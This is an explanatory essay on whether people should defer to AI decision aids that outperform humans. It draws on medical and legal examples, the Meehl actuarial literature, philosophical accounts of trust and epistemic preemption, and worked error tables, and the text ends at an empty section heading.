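# Should people trust AI-assisted decisions more when the model is shown to be more accurate than humans?

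## What it means to trust a more accurate model

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person or case that uses an AI model's output, whether a human or the system makes the final choice. Radiologists use AI models to look for disease in scans, US courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and banks to judge who will repay a loan. In some of these tasks, the models now make fewer errors than the people who used to decide without them. Whether that is a reason to trust the decisions more depends a good deal on what accuracy and trust mean, and on who is doing the trusting.

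*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) begins with a case in which the treating physician reads a patient's CT scan as normal and an AI system detects an abnormality. Suppose we add that the model has been right more often than the physician on past scans.

The physician has to decide whether to believe the flag and act on it for this patient, and may know things that the model was not given. Pozzi and colleagues find three answers in the literature: defer to the system, overrule it, or call in another physician whenever the first physician and the system disagree. They accept that each can sometimes be right but reject all three as general rules, partly because the physician and the model may both be wrong, or each may be partly right.

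The hospital, by contrast, decides once for thousands of scans whether to adopt the model and under what rules. It can accept some errors if the total number falls, so it may have good reason to buy the model even when its physicians have good reason to reject some of its flags.

The patient usually did not choose the model and has not seen its record, and can only decide whether to accept the result. A loan applicant or a defendant is in the same position. Some people do not get even that choice, because the output goes to someone else and changes how that person treats them. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of NarxCare, a set of algorithms widely used in the United States to score a patient's risk of misusing opioid painkillers. The score can affect how much a physician believes what the patient reports. A patient with a wrongly high score has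 a serious complaint, even if the scores are right about most people.

### Accuracy in a hundred scans

Accuracy is the share of cases in which an output matches the outcome or label that people accept as correct. Suppose 100 patients have a scan and ten scans really are abnormal. The base rate, or how common the condition is in the group, is 10 percent. The following invented figures show how a model might do.

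| | Abnormal scans | Normal scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the scan | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Model clears the scan | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The model is right about 9 of the 10 abnormal scans and 81 of the 90 normal ones, so its accuracy is 90 percent. Its sensitivity, the share of truly abnormal scans that it catches, and its specificity, the share of truly normal scans that it clears, also happen to be 90 percent. The nine healthy patients it flags are false positives, and the one sick patient it misses is a false negative. If the physician catches six of the abnormal scans and clears the same number of normal ones as the model, the physician is right about 87 scans. The model is more accurate only because it catches three more abnormal scans.

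The model's 90 percent accuracy is easy to misread. Someone who called every scan normal without looking would also be right 90 times in 100, but would miss every abnormal scan. Only half of the model's 18 flags are correct, well below what most readers would expect from "90 percent accurate", because the base rate is low, with only 10 of the 100 scans abnormal. If 50 were abnormal, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 45 of them correctly and five normal scans wrongly, so nine flags in ten would be right. In a screening programme where one scan in 100 is abnormal, about one flag in twelve would be right. The physician in the opening case wants to know how often a flag like this one is right, and cannot work that out from the model's accuracy alone.

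A model's overall accuracy does not show which errors it makes, and people affected by a decision in different ways mind different errors. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COMPAS, a system that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. An estimate that is too high can lead to an excessively harsh sentence, while one that is too low can put other people at risk.

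Measuring accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare the output with, and some decisions do not have one. Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical system called PE-TER, which recommends treatment for blood clots in the lung. Their patient is 75, with a small clot, kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the physician would give no treatment and watch the patient closely. The evidence is mixed, the clinical guidelines leave room for discretion, and the patient is worried about bleeding after bad experiences with these drugs. There may be no correct answer about whether to treat the clot, as there is about whether it exists, because treatment depends in part on how much risk of bleeding the patient will accept. Pozzi and colleagues therefore refer to the "performance" of the system's treatment advice rather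 than its "accuracy". Findings that a model is more accurate apply mainly to diagnosis and prediction, and even there a more accurate verdict does not guarantee a better outcome for the patient.

Many of the most accurate models are also opaque, meaning that people cannot usefully trace how they get from input to output. An engineer can print out every number inside a neural network, but the printout will not help a dermatologist see why the network classed a mole as cancerous. Zanotti and colleagues use the example of skin cancer systems, which match human experts in tests and in many cases outperform them, even though it is virtually impossible to reconstruct how a system arrived at a given prediction.

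### Reliance and trust

Relying on a model means acting on its output, whatever one feels about the model. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, under which relying on a person, an artefact or a natural process to do something means acting on the supposition that it will do it. Sailors who plan to leave at high tide rely on the tide in this sense, which doesn't require the tide to care about them.

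In a plain sense, trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something without checking each time. Many philosophers think this leaves out the most important part. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that to trust people is to depend on their good will, and that depending on their habits or fears is something less. Her best-known illustration is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down. She also imagines customers who must keep buying food from the local shop after someone has poisoned goods on its shelves. They still rely on the shop, and perhaps on the new security guard to scare off poisoners, but without trust. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected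 ill will". She adds that the person who trusts usually leaves something valuable in another's care and gives them some discretion over how to look after it.

On that account, a hospital can rely on a scan model's regularity as Kant's neighbors relied on his daily walk to set their clocks. In neither case is the regularity for the sake of those who rely on it.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses this line of thought to argue against the phrase "trustworthy AI", which a European Commission expert group had adopted in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Ryan distinguishes three kinds of theories of trust. Affective theories, such as Baier's, require the trustee to have good will. Normative theories require a trustee who ought to do what the other person expects and who can take the blame for failing. Ryan argues that AI meets neither requirement, because it feels nothing about the people who count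 on it and cannot bear responsibility. Rational theories require only a sensible prediction that the trustee will perform. AI can meet that requirement, but Ryan considers this reliance rather than trust.

The last step of Ryan's argument is questionable. To support it, Ryan borrows an example of an employer who treats female staff well only out of fear of the law. The staff can predict good treatment, so a rational theory would have to count that as trust, which seems wrong. The example works less well for software than for employers, because the employer's bad motive is what makes trust inappropriate, and a scan model has no motives. Ryan's second argument, which does not depend on the example, is that calling a machine trustworthy makes it easier for its makers to pass their responsibility on to it. Ryan is happy for people to trust those makers and the organisations that use their products.

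Zanotti and colleagues reply that trust in AI need not be the same as trust between people. They propose a separate notion for machines that requires reliability, fairness, reasonable transparency and respect for human autonomy. A skin-cancer system can do very well in testing and still do significantly worse on dark skin, and they want a word for what such a system lacks. One could object that they have put the label "trust" on a list of good properties. They anticipate a version of this objection and answer that both kinds of trust build on reliability, require something more, and matter when the person relying on someone or something is vulnerable. That may or may not justify using the same word. But they agree with Ryan that a good record, however long, does not by itself make a model trustworthy.

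Other accounts give the record more weight. In earlier work that Durán and Pozzi discuss, Ferrario and colleagues held that a physician begins to trust a system when they stop monitoring it, and a long run of correct outputs tends to lead physicians to stop. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this differs from reliance, since people also rely on many things that they never check. Ferrario now treats trust as a property of reliance that measures how efficiently someone relies on the system. High trust can come from strong confidence in the system's reliability or from devoting fewer resources to monitoring. The philosopher Philip Nickel locates trust in the discretion that a physician hands over to a system, which recalls Baier's point about care. On his account, the physician expects the system to work as it should, but its developers are responsible for making it do so. The record is then evidence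 that they have met that responsibility.

Philosophers disagree about whether people can appropriately trust an AI system that cannot be explained. According to *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025), Baron holds that they can, given a sound inductive basis, while Fan holds that the system's opacity rules this out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

A record of accuracy supports reliance directly, because relying on a model requires only supposing what it will do, and past performance is evidence for that. The record supports trust only on some accounts of trust. The difference may matter little to the physician and the hospital, who decide when to act on an output and how much to check it. It matters more to the patient. Someone who asks "can I trust this?" before an operation may well be asking about the people in charge, and the model's error rate is at most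 part of the answer.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that researchers often measure as "trust": how trustworthy people think a system is, how willing they say they are to rely on it, and what they then do. It cites a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

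More reliance on a model is not always better. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes under-reliance as rejecting a useful system despite credible evidence that it performs well, and over-reliance as following a system despite evidence that it is unreliable. The goal is usually called appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. This standard works for scoring decisions afterwards, but it gives a physician little guidance while making one, because a physician who could already tell which of the model's flags were correct would hardly need the model.

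### Explanation, contestation and recourse

Besides accuracy, people affected by a decision often want explanation, contestation, or recourse, which are easy to confuse. If a bank refuses an applicant a loan after a model gives a low score, an explanation is the reason for the refusal, such as debts that were too high for the applicant's income. Contestation means challenging the decision as mistaken or unfair and having the bank reconsider it, for instance because one of the debts belongs to someone else with the same name. Recourse is a realistic way for applicants to get a different decision by changing their own situation, such as by paying off a credit card and applying again.

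A person can have an explanation, a way to contest the decision, or recourse without having the others. A loan applicant may learn that a short credit history led to the rejection, but have nothing to dispute and nothing to do except wait. Another may get a false debt removed from their file and win the loan without ever learning how the model weighed it. The patient with the flagged scan has no recourse in this sense, because they cannot change their lungs to get a different result, but they can still contest the reading and ask for another.

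An explanation of a model's output does not show that the output is correct. Durán and Pozzi describe a system that classifies a mole as melanoma because the mole is asymmetrical and more than 6 mm across. Someone who knows this may not understand why those features lead to that label, and the label may still be wrong.

### Three positions

Some people hold that a decision-maker should defer to whichever source is more accurate. In the strictest form of deference, called preemption, the source's verdict replaces the decision-maker's own reasoning entirely. Others treat the model's output as evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, to weigh with everything else the decision-maker knows. Philosophers call this the total evidence view. Still others hold that the people affected by a decision are entitled to reasons they can understand and dispute, however accurate the model is.

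## The case for following whichever source is more accurate

The oldest evidence for this view concerns formulas simple enough for a clerk to work out on paper. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two methods of predicting what a person will do. In the clinical method, a professional reads the file, perhaps interviews the person, and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, someone puts the facts into a formula built from past cases and accepts the result. The methods differ in how the facts are combined, not in who gathers them, so a formula can use a psychologist's impression that a patient is anxious if the psychologist records it as a number.

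Meehl, who practised psychotherapy himself, found about 20 studies that compared a formula's predictions with those of professionals, on questions such as which students would get good grades and which prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better. Many of the results were close to ties, but even a tie favours the formula, because it costs much less than a psychologist's time.

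In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that almost all of the nearly 100 comparisons in the social sciences showed the same pattern. They describe the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's work on telling psychosis from neurosis using 861 patients' answers to a long personality questionnaire. The 29 judges were right 62 percent of the time on average, and the best of them 67 percent. Goldberg's rule, which added a patient's scores on three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracted two others, was right 70 percent of the time. Goldberg and a colleague, Leonard Rorer, then let judges practise on 300 new cases with the correct diagnosis on the back, but none matched the rule's accuracy. When they gave some judges the rule's answer for each patient and told them how accurate it was overall, those judges improved a little. Every one of them would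 still have done better by copying the rule each time, which makes this an especially clear case for preemption.

In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), the standard review, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from psychology and medicine that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They clearly did better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts clearly did better in 6 to 16 percent. The formulas' advantage held across tasks and did not shrink when the experts had more experience. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

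These figures are often cited, but they are modest. In roughly half of the studies, the expert and the formula were about equally accurate. The case for formulas rests on how rarely the expert was clearly better. A hospital that knew nothing about a new task except this record should use the formula and then check how it performs, since the expert might be more accurate in as many as one task in six.

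### Why simple formulas do well

Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a crude formula can predict well. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. In a proper linear model, a statistician chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes. Dawes called a model improper if its weights are chosen any other way. They can all be equal, or even random, as long as each fact counts in the right direction.

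One of Dawes's examples is graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with faculty ratings of the same students some years later, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Dawes took each applicant's grades, test scores and the quality of their undergraduate college, put them on a common scale, and added them with equal weights. That sum did much better than the committee, with a correlation of 0.48. The comparison is a little hard on the committee, because faculty could only rate applicants it had admitted, and a narrow range of people makes any selector look less accurate.

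Equal weights work because favorable factors tend to occur together. Applicants with high grades usually have high test scores too, so changing the weights seldom changes who ranks near the top. Most of the skill lies in choosing the right factors and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and experts are good at both.

People are less consistent than formulas in how they combine facts. A tired parole officer may judge a file more harshly on Friday afternoon than on Monday morning, or go easy on one prisoner because the last one was so much worse. A formula gives the same file the same score. To measure how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy, Goldberg built formulas that imitated individual judges, using only each judge's past verdicts. The formulas generally predicted better than the judges did. They had no information that the judges lacked, so their advantage must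 have come mostly from applying each judge's own policy consistently.

In a 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated particular features of each biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the separate features did. So the pathologists were picking up useful information from the biopsies but losing it when they combined it into an overall rating.

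Experience improves professionals' predictions less than people expect, partly because they often never learn how those predictions turned out. A psychologist who assesses someone for a court may not hear what happened to them afterwards, and a bank never finds out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Only some of this carries over to current AI. Like Dawes's formulas, a model that reads scans does not get tired. But those formulas used a few facts chosen by experts, while a neural network uses patterns learned from data, some of which may hold only at the hospital that supplied the data. A large language model can also give different answers when run twice on the same case. The case for following a modern model therefore has to rest on that model's own record. Meehl's literature is a reason to take such a record seriously when it conflicts with professional pride.

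### Ignoring the record as a failure of reasoning

The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout argue that a professional who disregards these results is reasoning badly. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), they judge a way of reasoning by how reliably it gives true answers to problems that matter, relative to the effort it takes. When an expert and a well-tested formula have the same evidence, the formula is at least as reliable and usually more so. By that standard, an expert who knows this and still relies on personal judgement has chosen the worse method, however carefully they use it.

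Most experts would say they follow the formula except when they can see that it is wrong. Bishop and Trout think these exceptions cause much of the damage. Real exceptions exist, but people see far more of them than there are, as Goldberg's judges did when they saw the rule's answer and changed it for the worse. Experts' feeling that they understand a case is poor evidence that they do. Bishop and Trout think this feeling and overconfidence are a large part of why experts resisted formulas for half a century.

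Their claim depends on the person and the model having "the same evidence". A parole board that works from the file has little to say against it. But a physician who has examined the patient has information that the model lacks. To show that using this information is bad reasoning, one must also show that physicians who use it are right less often than the model is without it. That is sometimes true, but it has to be shown for each task, because a general record of formulas beating experts doesn't establish it.

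### Doing without an explanation

Nobody can check a deep neural network by hand, as anyone could with Goldberg's rule. Many people think that a model whose workings are obscure should not guide serious decisions, even if it is accurate. Several philosophers have replied that requiring models to be understandable does more harm than good. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, discusses the arguments of Alex John London, of Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, and of Maya Krishnan together because he thinks they all ultimately appeal to outcomes.

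London's 2019 argument is about medicine. People expect experts to be able to explain why their recommendations are right. Structural engineers can do this for a bridge because they understand the forces involved, but physicians often cannot do it for a treatment. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence that patients got better justified these treatments.

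Relying on medical explanations has also harmed people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A physician in 1950 could have clearly explained to a patient why she needed the larger operation, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial London cites, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol, which many expected to protect them. They had higher rates of cancer and death than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

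London adds that physicians' own judgement is opaque. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials, the physician adjusts the treatment, and often no one, including the physician, can say exactly how. Researchers can at least run a model on thousands of past cases and measure its errors. A hospital that picks a less accurate but simpler model will miss some diseases and send some healthy people for needless tests. London argues that unless the simpler model brings patients some benefit to make up for this, a blanket preference for it is "a lethal prejudice".

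The standard counterexample is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the score to decide whom to send home, some of them could have died as a result. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the mistake. London replies that the network was right about who dies under the usual care, which is what its data covered. Nobody had tested whether it could predict who would die without that care. London proposes testing a model on the exact decision it will inform, and forbidding other uses until someone has tested those too.

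That reply is logically right, but it also partly supports the other side. Someone has to notice that the tested question differs from the practical one, and here, seeing how a model treated asthma helped people notice. London's own proposals are also stricter than "use the more accurate model". Before a hospital adopts a system, he wants trials that follow patients forward in time, compare the system with standard care, and measure outcomes that matter to patients. An accuracy score on stored scans would not be enough. His argument is also about fields where people understand the causes poorly, so it may not extend to a bank refusing a loan under rules it made itself.

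Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. For example, most people who trust a thermometer could not say how it works. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma apply this theory to software and call the result computational reliabilism. In their view, a physician can be justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right because a reliable system calculated it. They acknowledge that this does not make the system any less opaque.

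Their idea of "reliable" requires much more than a high score. Buijsman explains that it covers how people specified, coded, used and maintained the system, and that it draws on formal checks of the software, performance measures, the experts' competence and the standards of the research field. A system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces would be unreliable in this sense even if it did well in a test. Experts have good reason to think that face shape does not indicate criminality, so the good result probably reflects something odd about the photographs.

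This stronger standard excludes some bad models, but it also makes reliability harder to establish. A hospital cannot judge reliability from the accuracy figure in a sales brochure, and a patient can hardly assess it at all. The standard is also in some tension with London's view, since opaque models appeal to him partly because they can succeed where expert theory has nothing useful to offer. The two views may be compatible if experts can veto a model when they know its inputs are irrelevant, but need not explain why good inputs work. Durán and Jongsma also don't tell physicians to do whatever a reliable system recommends. They think a justified belief in the result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it, and that physicians still have to deliberate about what is best for the patient.

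In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan asks what people want from interpretability, roughly a model's being understandable to humans, and whether they could get it another way. They want justification for relying on the output, and here Krishnan gives much the same answer as Durán and Jongsma. They also want protection against discrimination. A bank that wants to know whether its model treats women worse can compare its decisions and errors for women and men, and can use established techniques to correct a bias it finds. None of this requires anyone to follow the model's reasoning. Examining that reasoning might even be less informative, since a model that never sees an applicant's sex can still treat women worse by using other facts that correlate with it. But the bank must know which applicants are women, have enough of them to compare, and actually run the check.

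Buijsman connects all three arguments to what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial aims to convict the guilty and free the innocent, but no procedure always succeeds. On this view, a trial procedure is just if it gets the right result often enough, and a particular verdict is justified because the court followed the procedure. Using an accurate model could be justified in the same way. Buijsman acknowledges that none of the philosophers frames the argument this way. He also thinks the argument is incomplete even on its own terms, because the quality of the final decision depends on what people do with the model's output.

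### The 2026 proposal to take the physician out

All of these arguments allow a physician to have the final say. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in August 2026 in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA), questions whether the physician should. It is by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal Khosla, who runs a healthcare company. They limit their claim to five mental tasks: gathering relevant information from the patient, working out the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The claim does not cover surgery or childbirth.

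One argument for following the more accurate source starts from the premise that generative AI already matches or beats physicians at tasks such as interviewing patients and diagnosing illness. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists some of the evidence. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians who reviewed the conversations approved of how Google's AMIE system drew out the patient's complaint 97 percent of the time, against 50 percent for human physicians. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists who worked on 302 of those cases did so in 15.9 percent. A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Physicians can normally use all three, so the comparison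 probably overstates the system's advantage in ordinary practice.

Proponents also expect the accuracy gap between models and physicians to widen, because the models keep improving while physicians who rely on them lose practice. Specialists who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance already show signs of losing skill.

The most contentious premise is that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also better than the two together. The essay supports this with reviews of experiments in which people worked with and without AI. Emanuel argued in an interview that the better the model gets, the more likely a physician who overrules it is to be wrong. His example, reported by Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, was a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and gets ten wrong, and a physician overrules it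 30 times. At most ten of those changes can be corrections, so at least 20 turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the model had made 100 errors, all 30 changes could have been corrections.

If the physician overruled the model only five times and was right on four of them, the errors would fall from ten to seven, so overruling the model does not necessarily make things worse. The premise therefore depends on people overruling good models too often and in the wrong cases. Goldberg's judges did this with a formula that was right only 70 percent of the time.

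The Khoslas have a financial interest in AI. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, whose model supplies some of the evidence, and holds stakes in other AI companies. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online. According to Southwick, he has written that the company's founding mission was to prove that AI could outperform humans at the core mental work of medicine. These interests are a good reason to check which studies they chose and how they described them. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, thinks critics made too much of the conflict because, by his account, most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would welcome a rule that every essay by someone with a conflict of interest appear beside a rebuttal by someone without one, as long as it also covered drugs and devices.

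The AMA and the essay were mostly addressing different questions. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* quotes the association's chief executive, John Whyte, asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people wouldn't, but that doesn't show whether the model or a doctor would treat them better. Whyte is more convincing when he says that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which came out the same week, makes physicians responsible for balancing competing risks and for decisions that fit the patient's own circumstances and goals. That work remains even when the diagnosis is more accurate. But the document assumes that physicians will do it best, which is part of what the essay disputes. By October the association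 was asking for something testable. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, its framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, holds that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence.

Other physicians criticised the evidence. The cardiologist Eric Topol said that none of the studies came from real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". That is an overstatement, since Medical Economics describes a randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI and reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under standard care. But Emanuel himself concedes that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics. He attributes this to a lack of rules on liability, regulation and payment. He may be right about the cause, but the claim still needs more evidence from real clinics.

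Sumant Ranji, a physician, draws on decades of efforts to improve hospital care to object that most of the studies measure steps in care, and that improving those steps does not always help patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the share of treatments that failed. The trial supports his general point, but it is weaker evidence against the essay, which predicts disappointing results when AI advises clinicians, as it did in Kenya.

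The closest exchange was with the physician Robert Wachter, who had called AI-only care medicine's economy class in his book *A Giant Leap*. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) contains a rejoinder by Emanuel and Baker-Butler and a short introduction by Wachter. Wachter accepts that AI will often beat physicians when it gets a well-chosen set of facts, and that physicians who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But real patients often do not know which facts matter. He points to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed cases much less well when laypeople described them than when it received a written clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople were describing somebody else's symptoms, and that a person with the worst headache of their life would not call it merely bad. Their criticism is fair, but it also applies to AMIE, which they cite in reply,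 because AMIE's patients were actors.

Wachter also worries that replacing physicians with AI may be like replacing a hotel doorman with an automatic door, where the hotel finds out too late what else the doorman did. He thinks patients will still value what physicians offer besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. Prasad is less sure that this protects physicians' jobs. He guesses that an oncologist might spend 5 percent of the week in long talks about the end of life, and notes that a nurse or a palliative care doctor could lead many of those. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that two other physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but insist that a human must be accountable for the treatment however accurate AI becomes.

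### The errors that refusal causes

Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond to the doorman analogy by saying that keeping doormen does not kill anyone. They compare physicians who supervise AI to people who keep driving cars with automatic safety features when a self-driving car would kill fewer people. In the rejoinder Wachter published, they cite estimates that American doctors get about 12 million diagnoses wrong each year, and that 15 to 35 percent of older people living outside institutions take drugs specialists consider unsuitable for their age.

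The arguments from Meehl onwards share the moral premise that a hospital, court or bank that chooses the less accurate of two methods is responsible for the extra errors, which affect real people. In the example of 100 scans, a hospital that turned the model down would give three more sick patients a clean result and spare nobody a false alarm, but nobody would ever know who those three were. A patient whom the model misdiagnosed could be identified and would probably have a lawyer, and Emanuel admits that the public forgives a death caused by a person more readily than one caused by a machine.

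This premise is hard to reject outright, since neither a professional's pride nor a general dislike of machines justifies missing a cancer. But it depends on a correct comparison, and Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose. He wants studies to find out. The premise also settles which method to follow only when one is better on every measure, as in the scan example. If the model had caught three more abnormal scans but also led the hospital to send 20 more healthy people for biopsies, the hospital would have to decide how many needless biopsies it would accept to catch one more cancer, which accuracy measurements can't determine.

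## The case for weighing the model's output against one's own evidence

A physician who accepts that a model has the better record still has to decide what to do with their own reading of the scan. Preemption is the view that the model's output should replace that reading. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about practical authority, the authority to tell people what to do. In one of his examples, two people in a dispute give their reasons to an arbitrator, who weighs them and makes a ruling. The ruling has to replace those reasons, because if each person followed it only when it matched their own view of the dispute, they might as well have skipped the arbitration.

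Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief in a 2012 book. On her account, the fact that an authority believes something, such as that a scan is abnormal, is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" instead of being added to them. People who preempt can still remember their own reasons, but they no longer base the belief on them. According to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski allows an object or even a strategy to be an authority, so a model that reads scans could be one.

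The main argument for preemption is about track records. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a survey of the debate, traces it to Raz. If I always adopt the judgement of a source that is right more often than I am, my rate of mistakes falls to the source's rate. If I sometimes go with my own judgement instead, I swap better answers for worse ones. The source has to be a good deal better, though. Jäger notes that someone who is right 78 percent of the time would not normally treat a source that is right 80 percent of the time as an authority.

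Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the version for AI systems "AI preemptionism". He thinks it is especially tempting because some narrow systems do not get tired and have no career or income at stake (though the companies that sell them do). Bjerring and Busch, whose work Pozzi and colleagues discuss, hold a similar view. They think a physician's verdict should match that of a superior system, and a physician who departs from it must justify the exception, but they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred care.

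A driver can obey a speed limit while thinking it is too low, but a physician can't believe that a scan is abnormal while thinking it is normal. A hospital can therefore require another scan whenever the model flags one, and a physician who thinks the flag is wrong can still comply. That rule preempts the physician's decision about whether to rescan, but it doesn't settle what the physician should believe about the original scan.

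### Counting the disagreements

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time and a person 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong. On average, 100 cases will look like this.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
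| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The person and the model disagree in 26 cases, and the model is right in 18 of them. Always following the model gives 90 right answers. A person who overrules it in a random half of the disagreements changes 13 answers, on average replacing nine right answers with wrong ones and correcting four wrong ones. That leaves 85 right answers, a loss of five, as the track-record argument predicts.

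But suppose the person overrules the model in only ten cases and is right in seven of them. The total rises to 94, better than either alone. The person's own accuracy hasn't changed, but they can tell which disagreements to act on. Since a bad overruling loses as many right answers as a good one adds, overruling helps only if the person is right more than half the time. Across all 26 disagreements, the person is right in eight, or 31 percent. People should therefore overrule the model only when they can identify cases in which they are right more often than it is.

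The track-record argument is weaker than it looks because it applies only to people who weigh the answers badly. In this example, someone who weighed the two answers by their known accuracy would never overrule the model, because it is right 90 percent of the time and they are right 80 percent of the time. They would get the same 90 right answers as someone who preempts. Weighing lowers accuracy when people give their own answers too much weight, as Goldberg's judges did.

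The physician's answer is useful even when it never changes the verdict. When the physician and the model agree, they are right in 72 of 74 cases, or 97 percent. When they disagree, the model is right 69 percent of the time. Strict preemption would leave the physician 90 percent sure either way. A surgeon might operate at 97 percent confidence but order another test at 69 percent, so ignoring the physician's reading could harm the patient even though the model is more accurate.

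These figures also somewhat support calling in a second physician after every disagreement, as Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose. If the second physician is also right 80 percent of the time, makes errors independently of the first physician and the model, and has the deciding vote, the final answer is right about 93 percent of the time. This requires 26 extra readings. Pozzi and colleagues object that a patient with a clot in the lung may not be able to wait, and that the second physician may disagree with both the first physician and the model. Two physicians with the same training may also well miss the same things, and if the second always repeated the first one's answer, the final answer would be right only 80 percent of the time.

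A model and a person can also make the same errors. Both may miss a faint tumour, and a model trained on physicians' labels may have learned their mistakes. In the next table, the model is always 90 percent accurate and the person 80 percent, and only the number of cases both get wrong changes.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | Model right | Person right | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
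| 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 18 | 8 | 98 |
| 6 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 94 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

If the person is wrong every time the model is, overruling the model can never help, and preemption is correct. If they share six errors, perfect overruling would gain only four right answers. Agreement is also weaker evidence, because the two would agree in 82 cases and be right in 76 of them, or 93 percent instead of 97.

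A hospital cannot tell which row applies from separate accuracy scores for the model and the person, so it has to compare their answers case by case. It can expect less overlap in their errors when the two work from different evidence. In the PE-TER example, the system compares the patient's data with those of similar patients, while the physician hears about the patient's bad experiences with blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues say that the two are prone to different types of error for this reason. The arithmetic also covers only yes-or-no answers, but Pozzi and colleagues point out that the physician might respond to the system's advice by choosing a short course of blood thinners, which neither had recommended at first.

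### Objections to setting one's own reasons aside

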